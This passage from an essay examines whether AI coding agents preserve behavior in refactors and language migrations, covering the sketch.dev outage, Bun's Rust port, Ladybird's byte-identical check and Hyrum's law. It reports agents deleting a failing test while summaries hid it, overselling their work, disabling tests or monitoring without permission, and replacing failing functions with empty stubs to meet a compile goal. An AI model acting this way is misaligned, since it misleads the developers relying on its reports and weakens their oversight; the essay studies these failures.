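The test may have depended on auto-commit, in which case deleting it could have been correct. But its name suggests that it checked whether work could be resumed from a branch, and it may have been failing because the agent had broken that ability. The deletion alone doesn't show which. A developer who knew about it could have found out, but one who read only the summary and saw the remaining tests pass had no reason to check.

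To measure how often agents oversell their work, the researchers had a language model judge each session against written criteria. A case counted as severe if the misbehavior was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. The model found severe overselling in 1.8% of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1% of Transluce's own, or about 1.1% overall. It also found severe cases of agents weakening review or monitoring without permission in 1.9% of the SWE-chat sessions and none of Transluce's. In some of these cases, agents reasoned that they shouldn't disable tests and then disabled them anyway.

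The two sources differ so much that neither rate would necessarily hold at another company. The developers, tasks and models all differed, and Zhang warns against comparing models for the same reason. The rates also don't measure how often behavior changed. An agent can report honestly on a refactoring that broke something, or exaggerate its testing of a correct one.

### One word changed in moved code

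Incident reports can show how an agent's edit changed behavior, but they are a heavily selected sample. Somebody has to notice the problem, trace it to the edit and decide to publish it. A loop that takes a service down is much more likely to get that far than a change in the order of a table's rows. Companies also have reasons to keep failures private and publicize successes. Published cases are therefore weak evidence of how often agents change behavior.

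In July 2025, sketch.dev, a company that makes a coding agent, had an outage after a model moved a block of Go code. In the course of the move, `break` became `continue`. This simplified loop, which collects results one page at a time, shows the effect:

```go
for {
    page, err := fetch(cursor)
    if err != nil {
        // log it and continue with what we have
        log.Print(err)
        break
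    }
    items = append(items, page.Items...)
    if page.Next == "" {
        break
    }
    cursor = page.Next
}
```

If `fetch` fails, `break` leaves the loop and the program goes on with the items it has already collected. After the move, the error branch reads:

```go
    if err != nil {
        // log it and continue with what we have
        log.Print(err)
        continue
    }
```

In Go, `continue` starts the next round of the loop. Since `cursor` hasn't changed, the program makes the same request again, and if the request keeps failing, the loop never ends.

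According to the company, the agent moves code by deleting the old block and rewriting it in the new place, rather than cutting and pasting as a person does, so it can introduce an error anywhere in the copy. A comment near the changed line contained the word "continue", which may have made the agent more likely to write that word. In English, the comment describes what `break` does, but a Go programmer can also read it as a description of `continue`.

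A human reviewer approved the change. A reviewer normally sees moved code as deleted lines in one place and added lines in another, and has to compare them to notice one different word. The new version also looks plausible by itself because it agrees with its comment.

Ordinary tests could easily miss this too. When every request succeeds, both versions of the loop return the same items. If a test simulates a single failure, the new version tries again and finishes. To expose the endless loop, a test has to make the request fail every time and set a time limit.

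The company responded by giving its agent a copy-and-paste tool. The tool moves the original characters, which prevents retyping errors in code that should stay identical. It can't help when moving the code changes its meaning, as in the Eclipse example in the previous section.

### Bun's move from Zig to Rust

Bun runs JavaScript outside the browser and also installs packages, bundles code and runs tests. Its developers had written most of it in Zig, where programmers manage memory by hand, and had to keep fixing crashes and memory leaks. In May 2026 they replaced the Zig code with a translation into Rust, whose compiler rejects many memory-management mistakes. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes using up to 64 copies of Claude at a time to translate 535,496 lines in 11 days. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

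Sumner started Bun and now works for Anthropic, which makes Claude and bought Bun in December 2025. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5. His account is therefore also good publicity for his employer's product, although it describes several failures in enough detail for outsiders to check.

He asked for a mechanical translation that changed behavior as little as possible. The agents first wrote a guide that matched patterns in Zig to patterns in Rust, then translated the 1,448 files. For every file, one agent wrote the Rust code and two others looked for mistakes. Sumner gives an example of an error that a reviewing agent caught in code that compiled and looked reasonable. The new code called a library to close a connection, which the library does a moment later, but Rust freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would then have used the freed memory and tried to free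 it again.

At one stage the goal was to make everything compile, and some agents met it by replacing functions that had errors with empty stubs. Sumner also noticed long comments justifying workarounds. He told the reviewing agents to reject code that needed such a comment, and reports that these problems stopped within hours.

The main evidence that behavior stayed the same was Bun's own test suite. The suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests could run on both versions. On Linux it contains 60,624 tests, which make about 1.39 million checks. In the first full run on the project's test servers, 972 test files failed. Two days later, 23 failed, and the agents kept working until every test passed on Linux, macOS and Windows. Sumner says nobody skipped or deleted a test, and that he checked by hand that the tests were actually running.

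One test failed because the Rust parser improved on the old one. The test gave Bun a configuration file with 25,000 tables nested inside one another and expected an error. The old parser reported the error because it ran out of stack space, the memory that holds unfinished function calls. The Rust parser used less stack space and could read the file. Every test eventually passed, so somebody must have changed either this test or the parser.

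### Nineteen regressions after the tests passed

By 8 July, eight weeks after the merge, the developers knew of 19 regressions and had fixed them all. Sumner explains four of them, each of which has an entry in Bun's public bug tracker. He attributes most of the 19 to code that looks the same in both languages but means something different in each.

One involved a check that also did some work. In simplified form, the Zig code was

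```zig
assert(insertStale(file) == expected);
```

and the Rust code was

```rust
debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
```

The call inside the parentheses adds a file to the list that Bun uses to refresh a web page while a developer edits it. Zig's `assert` is an ordinary function, so the call always happens. Rust removes everything inside `debug_assert!` from release builds, the optimized versions that users run. In those builds the file was never added to the list, and refreshing failed in some projects that use React. Debug builds worked correctly, so only a test run on a release build could have exposed the difference.

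Another regression affected UTF-16 text, which stores characters in two-byte units. If a file had an odd number of bytes after its opening marker, the Zig version ignored the last byte. The Rust version crashed because an agent had replaced the Zig code with a library function that doesn't accept a leftover byte.

A third came from unfinished work. Bun keeps a list of long file names, and an agent had set its block size to 64 as a placeholder, where the original used 2,048. This lowered the limit from about 8.4 million names to 270,272. Some real projects have more than that, and they triggered an old bug, copied from the Zig version, that tried to write one position past the end of a list. The Rust version checks for this and crashed. On macOS and Linux, the Zig version ran without that check, so it would have written to the wrong memory if any project had reached its much higher limit.

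Running both versions would have easily revealed the last of the four. Bun's interactive update command printed the package name `oxfmt` as `oxfmtr`. The Zig version replaced color codes before inserting the name, but the Rust version replaced them afterwards. As a result, a character at the end of the name's hyperlink interfered with the color code that followed it, and the code's `r` appeared on the screen.

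The 19 regressions are consistent with the results of *SWE Refactor Bench*, in which most migrations that passed every recorded check still differed from the original somewhere. Bun probably has more differences than these 19, because a difference was counted only if it affected somebody who reported it or turned up in the team's own checks. The Rust version was also still available only as a preview on 19 July, according to the weblog of the programmer Willison (2026).

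The Rust version of Bun was already in wide use, however, because Anthropic had shipped it as part of Claude Code since 17 June. Sumner writes that "barely anyone noticed". Willison searched Claude Code's program file and found the names of 563 Rust source files, which confirms that people were running the new version but not that Bun behaved the same for them. Claude Code also uses only some of Bun's features, so its users would not have come across the misspelled package name.

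The developers changed other behavior on purpose. Sumner counts 128 bugs in the last Zig version that the Rust version no longer has. In one test, a program that bundled the same project 2,000 times used 6,745 MB of memory with the old version and 609 MB with the new one. If the observable interface includes memory use and crashes, these fixes are counterexamples to equivalence too.

### Ladybird's identical bytecode

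Andreas Kling, the founder of the web browser Ladybird, set a much stricter standard for a smaller migration. In *Ladybird adopts Rust, with help from AI*, Kling (2026) describes moving part of the browser's JavaScript engine from C++ to Rust. This part turns a script into a syntax tree, which represents its structure, and then into bytecode, a list of simple instructions that another part of the engine carries out. From the start, Kling required the output of the two versions to match byte for byte.

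Kling used Claude Code and Codex, but he chose what to translate and in what order. He guided the agents with hundreds of small prompts, then had different models search the result for mistakes. The work took about two weeks and produced about 25,000 lines of Rust. He estimates it would have taken him several months by hand.

The C++ and Rust versions produced identical output on 52,898 tests from test262, the standard test suite for JavaScript, and on 12,461 of Ladybird's own tests. Kling reports no regressions on either set and no loss of speed on the benchmarks the project tracks. If the C++ version already failed a test, the Rust version was supposed to fail it in the same way, so "no regressions" doesn't mean that every test passed.

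Comparing a script's bytecode gives stronger evidence than comparing what the script does when it runs. If a test runs only the true branch of an `if` statement, its results give no evidence about the other branch, but the bytecode contains instructions for both. If all the instructions match and the same runtime executes them, that script behaves the same on every input. The two versions may still differ on scripts that nobody has tried.

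The project reduced that uncertainty with a differential test that ran during ordinary browsing. Ladybird's February 2026 newsletter describes a setting that runs both versions on every script the browser loads. According to the commit that added the Rust code, the browser stops as soon as a tree or an instruction differs. Kling browsed the web extensively in this mode. Real websites contain scripts that test writers might never think of.

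The standard was stricter than any user needed. The comparison would have failed if the new list of instructions did the same thing as the old one but stored intermediate values in different places. The agents therefore had to copy such choices from the C++ version, and Kling admits that the result doesn't read like Rust written from scratch. He accepted that for the first version because it made the comparison simple, and planned to clean up the code later.

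This method suits a program that turns text into other text. Much of Bun deals with networks, files and running processes, where results depend on timing and other machines, so its developers could not have compared everything this way. They could have compared some parts, such as the code that translates TypeScript into JavaScript.

Ladybird deleted the old C++ code, about 20,000 lines, in March, so it could no longer run both versions side by side. The project evidently considered the approach a success, because by July it had also moved its style system and layout engine to Rust.

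On 31 March, a developer fixed a crash that occurred when the browser opened the project's own GitHub page. According to the Ladybird commit log, the crash happened when Rust code passed an empty piece of text to C++ code. The C++ code relied on the text having a valid memory address, which an empty text may lack. It is unclear from the log whether the translation or a later change introduced the fault. Matching bytecode could not have ruled it out, because the project's comparison did not cover how the two languages exchange data.

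## What developers expect to stay the same and leave unsaid

Kling specified exactly what had to match in Ladybird's migration. Most requests to keep behavior the same are vaguer, and the developer relies on whoever does the work to know which changes would matter.

### How engineers define refactoring

Kim, Zimmermann and Nagappan (2012), in *A Field Study of Refactoring Challenges and Benefits*, asked Microsoft engineers what they meant by refactoring. They sent 22 questions to 1,290 engineers on five products, including Windows and Office. All had used a form of the word "refactor" when describing their code changes in the previous two years. The 328 who took part, about a quarter, had worked in the industry for an average of almost ten years.

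When engineers defined refactoring, 46% did not mention preserving behavior, semantics or functionality. One wrote, "Rewriting code to make it better in some way." Another knew the strict meaning but said that in reality people usually refactor while adding features or fixing bugs.

Some of the engineers who left behavior out of their definition of refactoring apparently took it for granted that behavior would stay the same. When the researchers asked about the risks of refactoring, 77% named subtle bugs and regressions. If both percentages cover the same people, at least 23% left behavior out of their definition but named breaking it as a risk. The same doesn't hold for speed, since the researchers list performance among the things engineers refactor to improve.

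The Microsoft survey predates coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use them. 65% said they step in while an agent is working because it has misunderstood the task or is heading in the wrong direction, and 51% because it has changed more than they requested. The sample doesn't represent developers in general, because the researchers recruited through LinkedIn and a paid survey platform and kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening. Changing more than requested also doesn't always mean changing existing behavior, since it can mean adding an unwanted feature or making a needlessly large edit.

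Neither group of researchers reports which outputs developers expect an edit to leave unchanged. For a library with many users, one answer is that developers expect every output to stay the same.

### Hyrum's law

Hyrum Wright spent years at Google changing software that many other programs used, and found that even the simplest change to a library caused a failure in some distant system. Titus Winters gave the name Hyrum's law to Wright's observation that once an interface has enough users, each of the system's observable behaviors will have somebody depending on it, whatever the documentation promises.

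The more users a program has, the more likely it is that at least one of them relies on some accidental feature. If each user independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of relying on it, the chance that at least one does is about 0.1% with ten users and more than 99.99% with 100,000 users (1 − 0.9999^100,000).

The order of a set's elements is a typical accidental feature. The blog post *Hyrum's Law* (tom1299, 2022) repeats an example from a book about software engineering at Google. If a service always returns the elements of a hash-based set in the same order, users may assume that the order means something. CPython randomizes string hashes, which has the useful side effect of breaking that assumption before many callers depend on it.

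Hyrum's law is a generalization from experience, not a measured result. It predicts only that a change will affect somebody, which doesn't make the change wrong. Maintainers who treated every dependency as binding could never make their library faster, because someone might depend on its current speed. A developer whose script has two users can ask them both whether a change would affect them.

### Which changes matter to whom

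In nearly every project, developers expect the program to return the same results, report an error where it did before, and still be able to read its stored data. A developer who asks for a faster invoicing program doesn't add that customers must still owe the same amounts.

Other expectations depend on who uses the program and how:

| What changes | Harmless if | Harmful if |
| --- | --- | --- |
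| Order of results | The caller sorts them | The caller takes the first one |
| Wording of a log message | Only people read the log | An automatic alert searches for the old phrase |
| A web address | Nobody has saved or linked to it | Users have bookmarked it |
| A package's description | Only one team installs the package | Strangers find it through a public index |
| Running time | The caller waits for an answer | The caller gives up after two seconds |

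The broken bookmarks and the blank package page in *SWE Refactor Bench* belong in this table. An agent can't classify such a change from the program alone, because the second and third columns describe the users.

Developers disagree most about whether to preserve known bugs. Sumner counted 128 fixed bugs among the benefits of Bun's move to Rust, whereas Kling wanted the Rust code in Ladybird to fail the same tests as the C++ code. Even researchers with time to study each case can find it hard to decide what correct behavior is. Wang, Pradel and Liu, for example, were uncertain about 51 of the patches they audited.

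### A rounding bug that a report corrects

Suppose a company sells a subscription for $4.99 plus 20% tax, which it should round to the nearest cent. An old C program calculates the tax in whole cents:

```c
tax = price * 20 / 100;
```

The exact tax on a price of 499 cents is 99.8 cents, but C's integer division drops the fraction, so every invoice charges 99. Years ago an accountant noticed the missing cent and made the monthly tax report add one cent per invoice. For 1,000 invoices, the report adds $10 to the $990 in the database and shows the correct total of $1,000.

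Now an agent ports the program to JavaScript, where `price * 20 / 100` gives 99.8, and has to turn this into a whole number. `Math.trunc` gives 99, as the original did, and `Math.round` gives 100. If the agent uses `Math.round`, every customer pays a cent more than before, and the report shows $1,010 because it still adds its cent. The agent could easily make this change, since rounding looks like the better choice and is probably what the original programmer intended.

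The program's tests will still pass after the change if they use only whole-dollar prices, because 20% of a whole-dollar amount is always a whole number of cents. A characterization test on $4.99 would fail, but the agent couldn't learn from the failure that a report depends on the old value. If the report is a spreadsheet in another department, the agent won't find it by searching the repository.

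If the instruction was "output must be identical", the agent should keep the 99 and tell the developer about the apparent bug. The developer can then correct the tax calculation and the report together, in a separate change. Separating the changes also keeps the migration easy to check, because any difference in an invoice must be a mistake in the port. But the company goes on charging the wrong tax until somebody makes that change, which a busy team may keep postponing. The delay would be much harder to accept if the bug exposed customers' data. In either case, a silent correction is risky even when it is right, because nobody knows that the report has to change too.

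### "The same" in what respect?

Philosophers studied this difficulty with the word "same" long before coding agents existed. Nelson Goodman's "Seven Strictures on Similarity" (1970; published in French as *Sept restrictions regardant la ressemblance*, 2020) argues that calling two things similar means almost nothing until someone specifies in what respect, since any two things share some properties and differ in others.

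We can't measure how alike two things are by counting the properties they share. If we treat each property as the class of things that have it, then in a world of n things, any two of them share exactly 2^(n−2) classes, because each of the other n − 2 things can be in or out of the class. Every pair therefore has the same count, so by this measure two copies of an invoice are no more alike than an invoice and a cloud.

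We therefore have to choose which properties matter, and the choice depends on who is comparing and why. In Goodman's example of luggage at an airport, a passer-by may notice its shape and color, but the pilot cares mainly about its weight, and the owner about where it is going and whose it is. Similarly, an accountant would compare two versions of a billing program by their invoices, and the engineer who runs the server might compare their memory use.

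A port to another language can't share every property with the original, even if the developer asks for "identical" rather than "similar" behavior. Once the developer specifies that the invoice amounts and error codes must match, the word "identical" adds nothing. Goodman likewise concludes that "similar" becomes superfluous once somebody has named the shared property.

An instruction that says what must stay the same can still be misunderstood. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein imagines a pupil who is taught to continue a series by adding 2. The pupil's answers are right up to 1,000, but then he writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and thinks he is going on in the same way. The teacher can't correct him by repeating "do the same", because they disagree about what counts as the same. Every answer up to 1,000 fits both the teacher's rule and the pupil's, just as many different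 programs can pass the same tests.

The teacher could explain further, but the pupil could misunderstand that explanation too. *Hauptli's Lecture Supplement on Wittgenstein's Philosophical Investigations* (2014) quotes Wittgenstein's remark that "Explanations come to an end somewhere," from the opening example of a shopkeeper who reads "five red apples" on a slip of paper and knows what to do. At that point people rely on shared training and habits.

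John Searle calls such shared assumptions and practices the Background. *The limits of expressibility* (Recanati, 2002) discusses Searle's example of a restaurant customer who orders steak with fried potatoes and takes it for granted that the waiter won't deliver the meal to his house or encase the steak in concrete. Someone who is told to cut the grass and stabs it with a knife has also not done what the speaker asked, although "cut" has its ordinary meaning. In *Literal meaning* (1978), Searle argues that the literal meaning of a sentence generally applies only given assumptions of this kind.

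"Output must be identical" also depends on unstated assumptions. A competent colleague knows without being told that the new program may run faster and store its data at different memory addresses, that it will print today's date instead of the date in last week's output, and that it must not change what a customer owes.

Recanati gives two reasons from Searle's work why nobody can write down everything they assume. The number of assumptions is indefinite, and any sentence that states one relies on further assumptions. Searle had earlier held that speakers can in principle say whatever they mean. The philosopher Jerrold Katz agreed, and thought that people leave things out because complete sentences would be far too long. On either view, a developer's real instructions will have gaps, but if the later Searle is right, longer instructions can close only some of them.

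### What a model can learn from public code

A coding agent may already share much of this background, because people who took it for granted wrote the code and discussions in its training data. Quine (1969) held that nothing is more basic to thought and language than our sense of similarity. If he was right, a model trained on human writing has had many chances to learn that sense.

Agents' behavior partly supports this. In the speed-up experiments, agents made code faster without treating running time as behavior to preserve, and most of the results passed the correctness tests. In *Brownfield Agentic Engineering*, an essay about using agents in old codebases, Osmani (2026) writes that agents can infer quite a lot from the code. He offers this as a practitioner's opinion, not a measurement.

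Knowing what matters doesn't prevent oversights, though. An agent can know that a server must handle uploads as before and still miss the effect of one space in a header, as happened with ChartMuseum.

A more serious problem is that much of the background is specific to one project. Osmani describes old systems in which the repository no longer fully describes how the software behaves, and other teams depend on behavior that nobody recorded there. A model could read all public code without learning about the accountant's extra cent, for example.

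A skilled new employee wouldn't know about the cent either, but would probably remember it after the first wrong report. An agent may start its next session with no memory of the mistake unless somebody has written it down. One developer told Wu and colleagues, "I end up spending more time explaining the codebase and correcting assumptions."

Better models should therefore need fewer reminders about general expectations. They could also discover more of the local ones if they can read the project's history, its issue tracker and other teams' code, but not those that have left no trace in anything they can read. No one knows how common such untraceable expectations are in ordinary projects.

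### Writing the expectations down

The cheapest remedy is a more specific instruction. For the billing program, it might be:

> Port this program to JavaScript. Keep every invoice amount, stored record and error code exactly as it is now, even where it looks wrong. Running time and the wording of log messages may change. List any suspected bugs, but do not fix them.

The second sentence covers the tax of 99 cents, even if the developer who wrote it has never heard of the report. A developer who knows which outputs matter can write such an instruction in a few minutes. Whether it works is less certain, because none of the refactoring experiments varied only the wording.

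It also goes against the way developers usually work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 11,579 sessions with the coding tools Cursor and GitHub Copilot, which found that developers rarely specify a task fully at the start and refine their requests as they go. That works for problems they can see, but they won't refine a request to fix an amount that is off by a cent if they haven't noticed the error.

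Developers can put lasting expectations in a context file, which an agent reads along with each task. Horikawa and colleagues suggest using it to forbid refactoring outside the task, and they advise requiring separate commits for cleanup. Osmani would include only what the agent can't easily infer from the code, such as outside constraints and the reasons for odd-looking decisions. "The tax report adds one cent per invoice" would be a good entry. Somebody has to keep the file up to date, or the agent may preserve behavior for a report that no longer exists. Neither source reports testing whether its advice reduces unwanted changes.

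A list of permitted differences can prevent false alarms when the developer compares the old and new outputs automatically. *SWE Refactor Bench* includes such a list for its C parser, which shows that the approach is feasible for one well-defined program, but it doesn't measure how many false alarms the list prevented.

An exemption that is too broad can hide the change the developer fears. Suppose the developer allows amounts to differ by one cent because calculations in two languages often round differently. Every changed invoice in the example will then pass the comparison, and the monthly report will be $10 too high. It would be safer to exempt particular fields, such as the time of printing, and to record the reason for each exemption.

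### Recording real traffic

A company can record the requests its old program receives and the responses it gives, and use them for differential testing, so that nobody has to think of every input that matters. In the billing example, the first recorded invoice for $4.99 would reveal the change. Ladybird's comparison on real websites was a related method, but one successful project doesn't show how many differences the method finds that ordinary tests would miss.

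The recordings may contain private data, which the company has to protect or remove. A month of traffic also won't include a calculation that runs only at the end of the year.

Even a complete recording would contain only the program's inputs and outputs, not what people did with the results. The comparison would show that 99 became 100, but somebody would still have to ask the accountants to learn that a report adds the missing cent.

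### Having the agent ask

An agent that can't tell which behavior the developer wants could stop and ask. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 57% of respondents wanted agents to pause when instructions were ambiguous. The figure was 66% among those who had stepped in because an agent misunderstood the task, and 40% among the others. Participants in an interview study, *From Correctness to Collaboration* (2025), likewise expected agents to identify gaps in their knowledge and ask clarifying questions. These answers don't show whether such questions prevent mistakes.

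Asking the developer is often worthwhile even when the agent is fairly confident. If an answer takes the developer five minutes and a wrong guess takes four hours to find and repair, asking saves time on average whenever the chance of a wrong guess is above 5/240, or about 2%. This assumes that the agent notices that there is a choice to make, and that the developer knows the answer and thinks before replying.

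Thoughtworks, a software consultancy, describes a project that depended on such questions. A sports data company had to replace a Java platform that covered more than 80 sports, and much of the logic was undocumented. The consultants used AI to extract the rules from the old code and told it to flag anything ambiguous for a human expert. Each rule had a green, amber or red confidence marker and a reference to the line of code it came from.

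For each new sport, extraction took four to six hours and expert review another six to eight. The firm warns that review can become the bottleneck, because several extractions can run at once while the number of experts stays the same. It also admits that a complete specification can still preserve an old bug. The account promotes the firm's own work and gives no error rate, so it is better evidence of how long asking takes than of how much it helps.

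An agent can also fail to ask because it doesn't notice the ambiguity, as when it writes `Math.round` out of habit. An agent that does object may not stand by its objection. *Your Wish Is My Commit* (2026) tested five models on 60 codebases by repeatedly asking them to refactor. All five kept editing when the code needed no further changes, and they often reversed their own decision to stop when the user kept asking. The experiment didn't test questions about unclear requirements, but it suggests that agents give way easily.

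The developer's attention is limited too. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 64% of respondents often approved at least one type of agent action without looking at it closely. These were actions like running commands or reading files, but developers could easily treat a stream of questions about behavior the same way. A developer might quickly say yes to "May I improve the rounding?" but is more likely to stop and think about "The old program charges 99 cents tax on $4.99, and the exact figure is 99.8. Does anything depend on the 99?"
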